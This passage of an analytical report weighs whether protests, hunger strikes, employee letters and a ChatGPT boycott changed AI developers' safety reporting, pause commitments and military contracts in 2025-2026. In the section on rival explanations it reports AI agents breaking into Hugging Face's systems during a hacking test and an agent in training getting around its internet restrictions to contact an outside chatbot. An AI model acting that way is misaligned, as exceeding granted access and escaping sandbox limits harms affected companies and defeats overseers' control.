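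Google's willingness to answer questions about its testers was the first thing to change after the protest. The next full test of its safety reporting was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google published a card and safety results with that model, according to a reader's comment on Mowshowitz's blog, but again did not name the outside testers in them. In a post of 11 December about its partnership with the UK institute, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test its models, including Gemini 3.

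| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First model card | 22 days after release | With the release |
| External testers | Google named three after 157 days, to TIME | Not in the card; Google DeepMind named three in December |
| Testing by the UK institute | Only after release, as Google confirmed in August | Before release, according to PauseAI UK |

Gemini 3 Pro did better in every row, but only modestly on naming testers. On release day in November, its card gave no more information about who had tested the model than the May card had. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, likewise records that Google mentions outside testing of its Gemini app but does not name the testers. Google DeepMind's December post also omitted the test dates that PauseAI had asked for.

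Google published Gemini 3 Pro's model card on time, but one case does not establish a habit. Google might have adopted a new rule, or the safety team might have happened to finish early. A lasting change would be more likely if later Gemini models had cards that came out on release day and named the testers.

### Other developers improved too

OpenAI is a good comparison because it is a direct rival that signed the same Seoul commitments and PauseAI's campaign did not target it. OpenAI released a tool called Deep Research in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, exactly as long as Google took with its first card. When it released GPT-5 that August, it published the report on the same day. With days of delay as the score, Google's change minus OpenAI's is:

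(0 − 22) − (0 − 22) = 0

By this measure, the campaign had no effect on punctuality, since OpenAI improved as much without it. But the estimate uses only two releases per company, and choosing different releases would change the result. OpenAI had promptly published a safety report for its o3 and o4-mini models in April, so its delay with Deep Research may have been an exception. If the comparison started from o3 instead, OpenAI would show no improvement, and the campaign's estimated effect would be the full 22 days. However, OpenAI refused that same month to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

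xAI had a poorer record than either. On 29 August TIME reported that the company had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Three weeks later, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the company referred to an existing card for Grok 4. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it was reporting on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation as well as on misuse and loss of control.

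xAI moved in the same direction although the campaign had not targeted it, which suggests a cause common to the industry. But xAI may have been reacting to criticism that the campaign prompted, because TIME's article on the PauseAI letter criticised the company by name before the September card came out. If so, the comparison with xAI understates the letter's effect.

### Journalists, researchers and new laws

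Press coverage explains the April changes better than protest does because the coverage came first. Fortune's reporters were asking questions within eight days of the release, and journalists wrote about both the missing card and the thin one. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported on 18 April that experts found it hard to assess the model's risks from what Google had published. Google published the longer card ten days later. The critics may have sped up its release, but Google had promised more detail before they complained about the first version.

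The effects of the press and the protesters are harder to separate in August. Google named its testers in reply to a TIME journalist, but TIME was writing about the letter, which 60 politicians had backed and which PauseAI UK had given it exclusively before publication. When Fortune asked Google about government testing in April, without such a letter, it got no answer. This contrast is the best evidence that the campaign had an effect.

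Google may instead have become more forthcoming because it had something better to report. In April, the honest answer would have been that the UK institute had received the model late or not at all. By August the institute had tested it, and Google could say so in its statement, though it had to admit that the institute got access only after release. Only internal messages could settle which explanation is right, and none are public.

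New laws, rather than protest, could well explain why Google published its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro sooner. The EU's duties on developers had begun to apply in August, and California's governor had signed SB 53 in September. A company preparing for both had good reason to publish its reports earlier. The same-day report for GPT-5 and xAI's new model cards fit this explanation, because those companies faced the same laws. The laws explain Google's reply to TIME less well, because neither required Google to give a magazine the names of its testers.

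Google's existing plans are another possible explanation. SecurityBrief reported that in May 2025 Google announced it was taking "extra time" for safety tests of Deep Think, a more powerful mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would seek further input from safety experts before releasing it widely. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter. So Google was already planning to consult outsiders ahead of at least one launch before the June protest. Three days before the protest, it told Foot that it continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting. That is consistent with such plans, but it is weak evidence of them because a company could say the same at any time.

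### PauseAI's claim of impact

PauseAI UK suggests that its letter had another result. It points out that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the UK institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, whereas the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The group does not claim that the letter caused the change.

The order of events is some evidence that the protests had an influence. PauseAI UK had publicised this specific failing in the company's home city, among politicians who oversee the institute. Google could also have conceded easily, because it already worked with the institute and could grant access without delaying a launch for long or telling competitors anything. By Luders's reasoning, even mild pressure might be enough to win a demand like that.

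But the claim has several weaknesses. Google had supplied earlier Gemini generations to the institute before PauseAI's campaign, so with Gemini 3 it may have resumed an old practice. Google and the institute were also expanding their partnership that autumn, which would have taken time to negotiate. Other pressures on Google had grown by November, including a hunger strike outside its London office over a different demand. Strictly speaking, PauseAI had not demanded access either. Its third demand was that Google disclose who tests its models and when, which Google could have met by announcing that no government had tested Gemini 3.

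The letter probably led Google to name the testers sooner, and it may have made early access for the institute somewhat more likely. It probably had little to do with Gemini 3's card arriving on time. No change in Google's reporting can be attributed to the June protest alone.

What Google conceded also fits the cost model. Giving a journalist three names did not commit the company to anything. A timetable for all future models, or a definition of deployment that included "experimental" releases, would have restricted every later launch. The first card may not even have been late by Google's own definition. PauseAI's timeline lists the card and the availability of the "Preview" version under the same date, 16 April, and Doshi had said that cards come with production releases, not experimental ones. Unless Google changes that definition, it can release another experimental model to the public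 without a card and still maintain that it has followed its own rules.

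## Hunger strikes and marches for a conditional pause

PauseAI asked Google for better safety reports. From September 2025, other activists asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a conditional pause, promising to stop if their rivals stopped too. By early December 2026, no head of a leading developer was known to have made that promise in the form the activists wanted. In the meantime, one company dropped an older promise to pause, several chief executives said the industry should slow down, and two companies halted or delayed some of their training.

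### Two hunger strikes with different demands

On 1 September 2025, three days after PauseAI UK published its letter to Google DeepMind, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no food. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and to have Dario Amodei explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left a letter with a security guard asking Amodei for a meeting, and said he would continue the strike until he got one.

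A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This was a much smaller demand than Reichstadter's, though The Standard treated the two as the same. Hassabis could have met it with one sentence, while Anthropic would have had to give up most of its business to meet Reichstadter's first demand.

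Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, but Sheremet carried on. Futurism reported that Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days and described it as having failed. Anthropic did not respond publicly in the first two weeks.

### The dispute over whether the strike was worthwhile

Mikhail Samin, who criticised the strikes online as they happened, thought Trazzi had chosen the wrong demand. He argued that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the American government made them, so the promise would only make DeepMind's position public. He suggested asking the companies to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. He also thought a hunger strike was a bad way to pressure someone the strikers didn't want the public to see as a villain.

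Trazzi replied that he wasn't presenting Hassabis as a villain and that he had given three interviews in the past day. He offered to review the results with Samin at the end of the year. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message, and invited Trazzi to post predictions.

Trazzi later responded with a 22-minute documentary about the strike. When he announced it, he cited coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and said that DeepMind employees had supported the strike internally. The coverage and support may count as results, but neither is a change in safety policy, and press coverage alone doesn't meet Samin's test. Staff support would matter most if it were widespread, but Trazzi didn't say in the announcement how many employees he meant or what they did.

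Another participant in the argument, who was also sceptical of hunger strikes, defended the demand on the grounds that DeepMind would give up almost nothing by granting it and the campaign would win a publicity victory. Under Luders's model, a demand that is easy to grant is also more likely to succeed, yet DeepMind didn't concede.

One explanation is that the disruption cost was also close to zero, since two people sitting outside an office for a week threaten very little revenue. The promise may also have been riskier than it looked. Giving in to a hunger strike encourages others, and an offer to stop work if competitors stop could raise questions under competition law. Amodei has since written that some forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

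### Stop AI's blockade and the trial

Stop AI, which has blocked OpenAI's entrances several times since 2024, wants a permanent, international ban on AI development. OpenAI could not grant that demand because it has no power over other companies.

On 22 February 2025, members of the group locked the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse and interfering with a business for the blockade.

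She argued necessity, that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. The jury rejected the defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August. Her supporters called it the first imprisonment for a protest against AI.

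There is no public sign that OpenAI changed a safety policy because of the blockade or the trial. The blockade kept the company from using a door for a while, and Kaufmyn faced most of the consequences. The trial brought her cause press coverage and an eminent witness. But Gazetteer SF reported that Stop AI was struggling to gain support in San Francisco, and Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

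### The marches of 2026

Trazzi later organised with Stop the AI Race, whose supporters marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Futurism put the turnout at nearly 200 and reported that the marchers wanted Amodei to commit publicly to a pause. On 11 July, "hundreds" walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*).

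The October protest had a different organiser and target. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, called a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at OpenAI's office. They wanted a freeze on development, mainly so that the public and Congress could set rules.

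Protesters gathered on both coasts on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Police in San Francisco arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors of Anthropic's building. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identified one of them, Reichstadter, as a co-founder of Stop AI. Many in the crowd wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, also attended, according to *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (KQED, 2026).

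Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building in New York's Times Square. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, reported that they were worried about pension savings, surveillance and military uses of AI, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of a conditional pause.

| Date (2026) | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
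|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | A public commitment to pause |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | "Hundreds" | An end to the AI race |
| 20 October | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | A freeze, and rules from Congress |
| 19 November | Anthropic, San Francisco | Over 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
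| 19 November | Nasdaq, New York | About 30 | Protection of pensions, stricter regulation |

The attendance figures are journalists' estimates and depend on the time of day. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing the Guardian, reports about three dozen people in San Francisco by 11:00 on 19 November, while Pho and KQED both report more than 100 for the whole event.

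These crowds are small for political protests. Anthropic raised about $81 billion that week at a valuation of $2 trillion, so any direct cost of a blocked lobby was negligible.

The protesters' demand also changed over the fourteen months, from a promise by a chief executive to an act of Congress and then to a ban on one kind of research. Movements often adapt this way, and the later demands partly address Samin's complaint about asking the wrong people. But the changes make success harder to judge, because a company can do something that resembles one of the demands without having responded to any of them.

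### What Hassabis said at Davos

Hassabis came closest to the promise Trazzi wanted when Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January 2026. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes an account by the writer Robert Wright. He added that he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as very advanced AI approached.

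Campaigners can fairly call this a partial success. Four months after Trazzi fasted outside his office to get a statement about a conditional pause, Hassabis spoke in favour of one. But he was answering Chang's interview question about what he would advocate, whereas Trazzi had asked him to say what DeepMind would do. A chief executive can advocate an industry-wide pause without committing his company to join one on any particular terms, and Google didn't have to change any document to match his answer.

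It is unclear whether the strike influenced his answer. The strike may have made a journalist more likely to think of the question. Hassabis's explanation was based on views he had held for years, and if those views were sincere, he might have given the same answer in August 2025. A transcript from before the strike in which he declined to support a conditional pause would be much better evidence of an effect.

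### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

But a month later, on 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect and removed the company's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. That promise had applied regardless of what anyone else did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

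If Anthropic had a new model whose safeguards were not good enough, under the old policy it would stop until they were. Under the new policy, it might stop if it were well ahead of its rivals, but it could continue if they were close behind, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic dropped its promise less than five months after Reichstadter's 30 days outside its building ended, so his protest evidently did not prevent the change. By the Future of Life Institute's count, three other companies did much the same, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have held out longer than they did. Its leaders publicly blamed competition. That explanation supports a conditional pause, since the competition would disappear if everybody stopped. But Anthropic didn't replace its old promise with one to stop if others did.

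### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps.

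According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei explicitly favoured checkpoints over a halt. A model that reached a given level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance or go on sale. He also rejected the idea that the activists had been right all along, writing that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then" because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

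Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither had endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't propose any policy. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

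Amodei's second step comes close to what the marchers wanted, because companies would slow down together and none would lose ground. But he did not promise to accept such a limit if the others did. A conditional pause that included Chinese developers would answer his worry about authoritarian states, but not his arguments that the technology has great benefits and can be made safe. In November Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise is also conditional, but the condition is the company's own judgment, and outsiders cannot tell when it has been met.

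In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set a good example. If Mowshowitz is right, a promise to stop would cast doubt on the reason for founding Anthropic, as well as reduce its revenue.

### The AI agents' break-ins as a rival explanation

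Amodei named two causes for the statements of September 2026, neither of them protest, though some campaigners might credit the preceding year of protest. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

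Both companies paused some work over the summer. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

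OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company was pausing all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and other work in which the models used tools. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop before making these pauses, but they were temporary and OpenAI chose when they would end.

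Timing alone can't separate the protests from the break-ins, because OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July and the July march took place on the 11th. Anything the companies did in the following weeks came soon after both. The other evidence favours the incident:

- Amodei described the incident at length as a reason for his change of mind. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which fits a discussion that began after the incident better than one that began with the hunger strikes a year before.
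- The measures fit the problem. Embedded evaluators would report incidents and check how companies train their models. The marchers had asked for a promise to stop, and nobody made one.
- The essay came 17 days after METR published its investigation of the incident, and 63 days after the march.

Amodei's silence about the marchers is only weak evidence that they didn't influence him, because he would have had reason to avoid crediting them even if they had. His essay does acknowledge pressure from employees of AI companies, by linking the words "pacing the frontier" to their open letter of that name. Coxon had also resigned publicly a few days before the essay appeared, and Alberto thinks his resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Street protests could plausibly have had an indirect effect by persuading some of these employees, given Trazzi's report of sympathy inside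 DeepMind, but no public evidence shows that the marches influenced Coxon or the people who signed the letter.

Ideas also passed from the companies to the protesters. In March, Trazzi told reporters at the march that AI capable of improving itself could lead to human extinction, six months before Amodei gave self-improvement as a reason to slow down. But Trazzi supported his warning by pointing out that the heads of the AI companies said the risk was real. Both sides had been voicing the same fear for years, so a similar phrase in Amodei's essay is poor evidence that he took it from the protesters.

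Commercial interest is another possible cause. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Alberto mentions the cynical view that the essay was marketing for the sale, though he takes Amodei at his word. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also benefit the leading companies. Commercial interest could explain the timing of the essay, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had interrupted its own training in August.

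On this evidence, protest probably had little direct influence on the September statements. The incident would have given Amodei and Altman a strong reason to speak even if there had been no marches, and it probably explains why they spoke in September rather than after the hunger strikes or the march in March.

### What the companies have done and what they have only said

Anthropic went further in November and postponed the main training of its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.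 A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

The delay is the closest Anthropic has come to a pause, and unlike the pause the marchers wanted, it didn't depend on rivals. It covers one large training run, while smaller research projects continue. Amodei wrote that he would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, whereas the protesters of 19 November wanted a ban.

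| Measure | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise to pause if all rivals pause | Not made; Hassabis said he thought he would advocate such a pause |
| Anthropic's promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Withdrawn in February |
| OpenAI's August pause in training | Carried out, then ended |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Under way; the company decides when it ends |
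| 14-day wait at Anthropic | An experiment |
| Industry-wide limits on the pace of progress | Proposed |

None of these measures requires a company to stop. The September White House accord, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, is voluntary. He describes Anthropic's November measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time". If Anthropic wrote the delay or the 14-day wait into its framework, SB 53 would make them harder to abandon quietly, though the company could still revise the text, as it did in February.

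A conditional pause is also difficult in practice because each company would need to know whether the others had stopped. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. If OpenAI and the other developers also admit evaluators, chief executives asked to promise a conditional pause will have less reason to object that nobody could check it.

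## Protest by employees and customers

AI developers depend on their engineers and paying users, which gives these two groups more leverage than the marchers had. Since 2018, their main disputes with AI companies have been about military and government customers, so the policy at stake was usually a restriction on how customers could use the AI. The exception is a July 2026 letter about the pace of AI development, which the employers endorsed.

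### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US defence department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and the number of signatories later reached about 4,000. They wanted Google to cancel the project immediately and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

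On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Both concessions fell short of the demands, because Google let the contract run until it expired and Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in areas other than weapons.

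Pi and colleagues credit the employees with halting Google's part in Maven, as does Reis (2025) in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*. The evidence for this is good. The employees made two written demands, the company answered both within about two months, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for Google. No new law was pushing the company in the same direction. The concession also cost Google fairly little, since managers valued the contract at about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested they hoped for far more later.

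The principles had some effect after the protest ended. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit them. (It also lacked some of the required government certifications.)

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new version by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The exclusion had lasted six years and eight months, more than twice as long as Anthropic's promise to pause, but Google could drop it without anyone's permission.

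### Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract announced in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October, employees who feared that Israel would use the technology against Palestinians published an anonymous letter asking both companies to pull out of the contract. The organisers counted more than 90 supporters at Google and more than 300 at Amazon.

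Google kept the contract. It said the work was for ordinary government ministries and did not involve highly sensitive or classified military tasks. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people within days, and the organisers put the eventual total at about 50.

The Nimbus contract reportedly barred Google and Amazon from withdrawing service, even under pressure from a boycott, and from refusing it to particular parts of the government. If those reports are accurate, the customer had made it harder for Google to give in to a protest before one began. Google could satisfy its staff over Maven by letting a contract lapse, but doing the same over Nimbus would have meant breaking one, which could have brought penalties and damaged the trust of other government customers.

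### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

During the dispute, almost 500 employees of Google and OpenAI, according to Townhall, signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they urged both companies to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open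 letter* quoted their statement that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

OpenAI signed anyway, but said its deal protected the same limits. The contract's wording therefore determines whether it defied the letter. OpenAI published parts of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). These allowed the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". They also barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control.

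The surveillance clause's limit on "private information" arguably left the Pentagon free to buy and analyse the records that data brokers sell of people's movements, web browsing and finances. On 2 March OpenAI added two clauses to its statement. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second extends this to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

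OpenAI added that the department had affirmed its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services. In its statement, OpenAI said that serving them would take "a new agreement", but Altman wrote in his post that it would take "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain.

The terms did change, and the second new clause dealt with the most specific criticism. It is less clear how much the change restricts the Pentagon, because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave room for collecting Americans' data as a by-product of watching foreigners. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled messaging had only raised more questions about what the company would do for the government. The update also added nothing on weapons, the staff letter's other subject.

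As of 3 March, the two sides had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)* later described the agreement as amended. OpenAI has published only excerpts, so outsiders can't check how the clauses fit with the rest of the contract or whether they remain in force.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

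Young activists had already started QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, in late January for other reasons, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump, and that the US immigration enforcement agency was using a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model. By mid-February, more than 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website.

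After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, the QuitGPT boycott claimed more than 2.5 million participants. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total includes people who had only pledged to stop using the app or had shared news of the boycott. Even if every participant had been a user who quit, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

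Better figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, but did not give the number of uninstalls. The table shows other changes, each measured from the previous day.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
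| US daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Daily users worldwide, 2 March | +3% | +10% |

ChatGPT's two falls in daily users add up to about 17%, but they came at a weekend, when many people aren't working or studying. Lee found a fall of only 2% compared with the previous week. She also reported that visits to ChatGPT's website on the Sunday were 17% lower than a week before, but she gives the comparison date as 23 February, which was a Monday, so part of that gap may be the difference between a Sunday and a working day.

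Claude's gain was clearer. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times larger.

These figures also do not show how many people stopped paying OpenAI. Removing an app does not cancel a subscription, as Engadget points out. The available payment data concern Claude and come from card transactions by about 28 million American consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in June that the number of consumers paying for Claude had grown by roughly 75% since January, with gains continuing after a spike in March. The data leave out free users and business customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*.

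The boycott can't explain all of that growth. The steepest rise in new subscribers ran from late January through February, mostly before OpenAI's deal. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes the rise to new products and viral marketing as well as to the dispute with the Pentagon. Three weeks before the deal, Fortune (2026) had already reported that ChatGPT's web traffic fell for two months in a row before recovering in January, while Google's Gemini was gaining users.

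### Why OpenAI changed the terms

The backlash very probably caused the amendment. The new wording came only three days after the deal, and Altman himself approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios. He told employees that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He publicly explained the surveillance clause by saying that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear. Executives rarely cite public pressure so openly, and no new law or safety incident that weekend explains the change better.

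It is much harder to say whose pressure mattered, because employees, users, civil liberties advocates and journalists all objected at the same time. Altman wrote to his staff before he shared the same message publicly, which suggests that he cared about their reaction, but any chief executive might do that. There is less reason to credit QuitGPT with the result, because it had begun with other demands and wanted people to leave ChatGPT whatever the contract said. It contributed by making it look as if OpenAI was losing money that weekend.

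The Pentagon also made it easy for OpenAI to give way. One official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon gave up something it said it had never wanted. A demand that OpenAI withdraw from the deal altogether would have been a much harder test of the protesters' influence.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

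On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing progress.

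The letter did not ask any company to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter in statements that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition and said its own research pointed to the need for tools to pace development. Neither company promised to slow down, to accept a limit if governments set one, or to pay for the tools, so either could continue training at full speed without contradicting its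 endorsement.

The letter seems closer to joint lobbying by staff and management than to a protest. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and Amodei signed it along with several of Anthropic's other founders. In "We Will Not Be Divided", by contrast, employees asked their managers to refuse a customer two uses of their models.

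Mowshowitz reproduced a count of signatures as a share of each company's workforce, using employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure must cover only part of the company, which employs far more people. Support was highest at Anthropic, where employees who signed were taking the same side as their chief executive. Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the launch-day list.

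Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that words such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. The two views are compatible, since the wording that made the letter so widely acceptable also let the companies endorse it without giving anything up.

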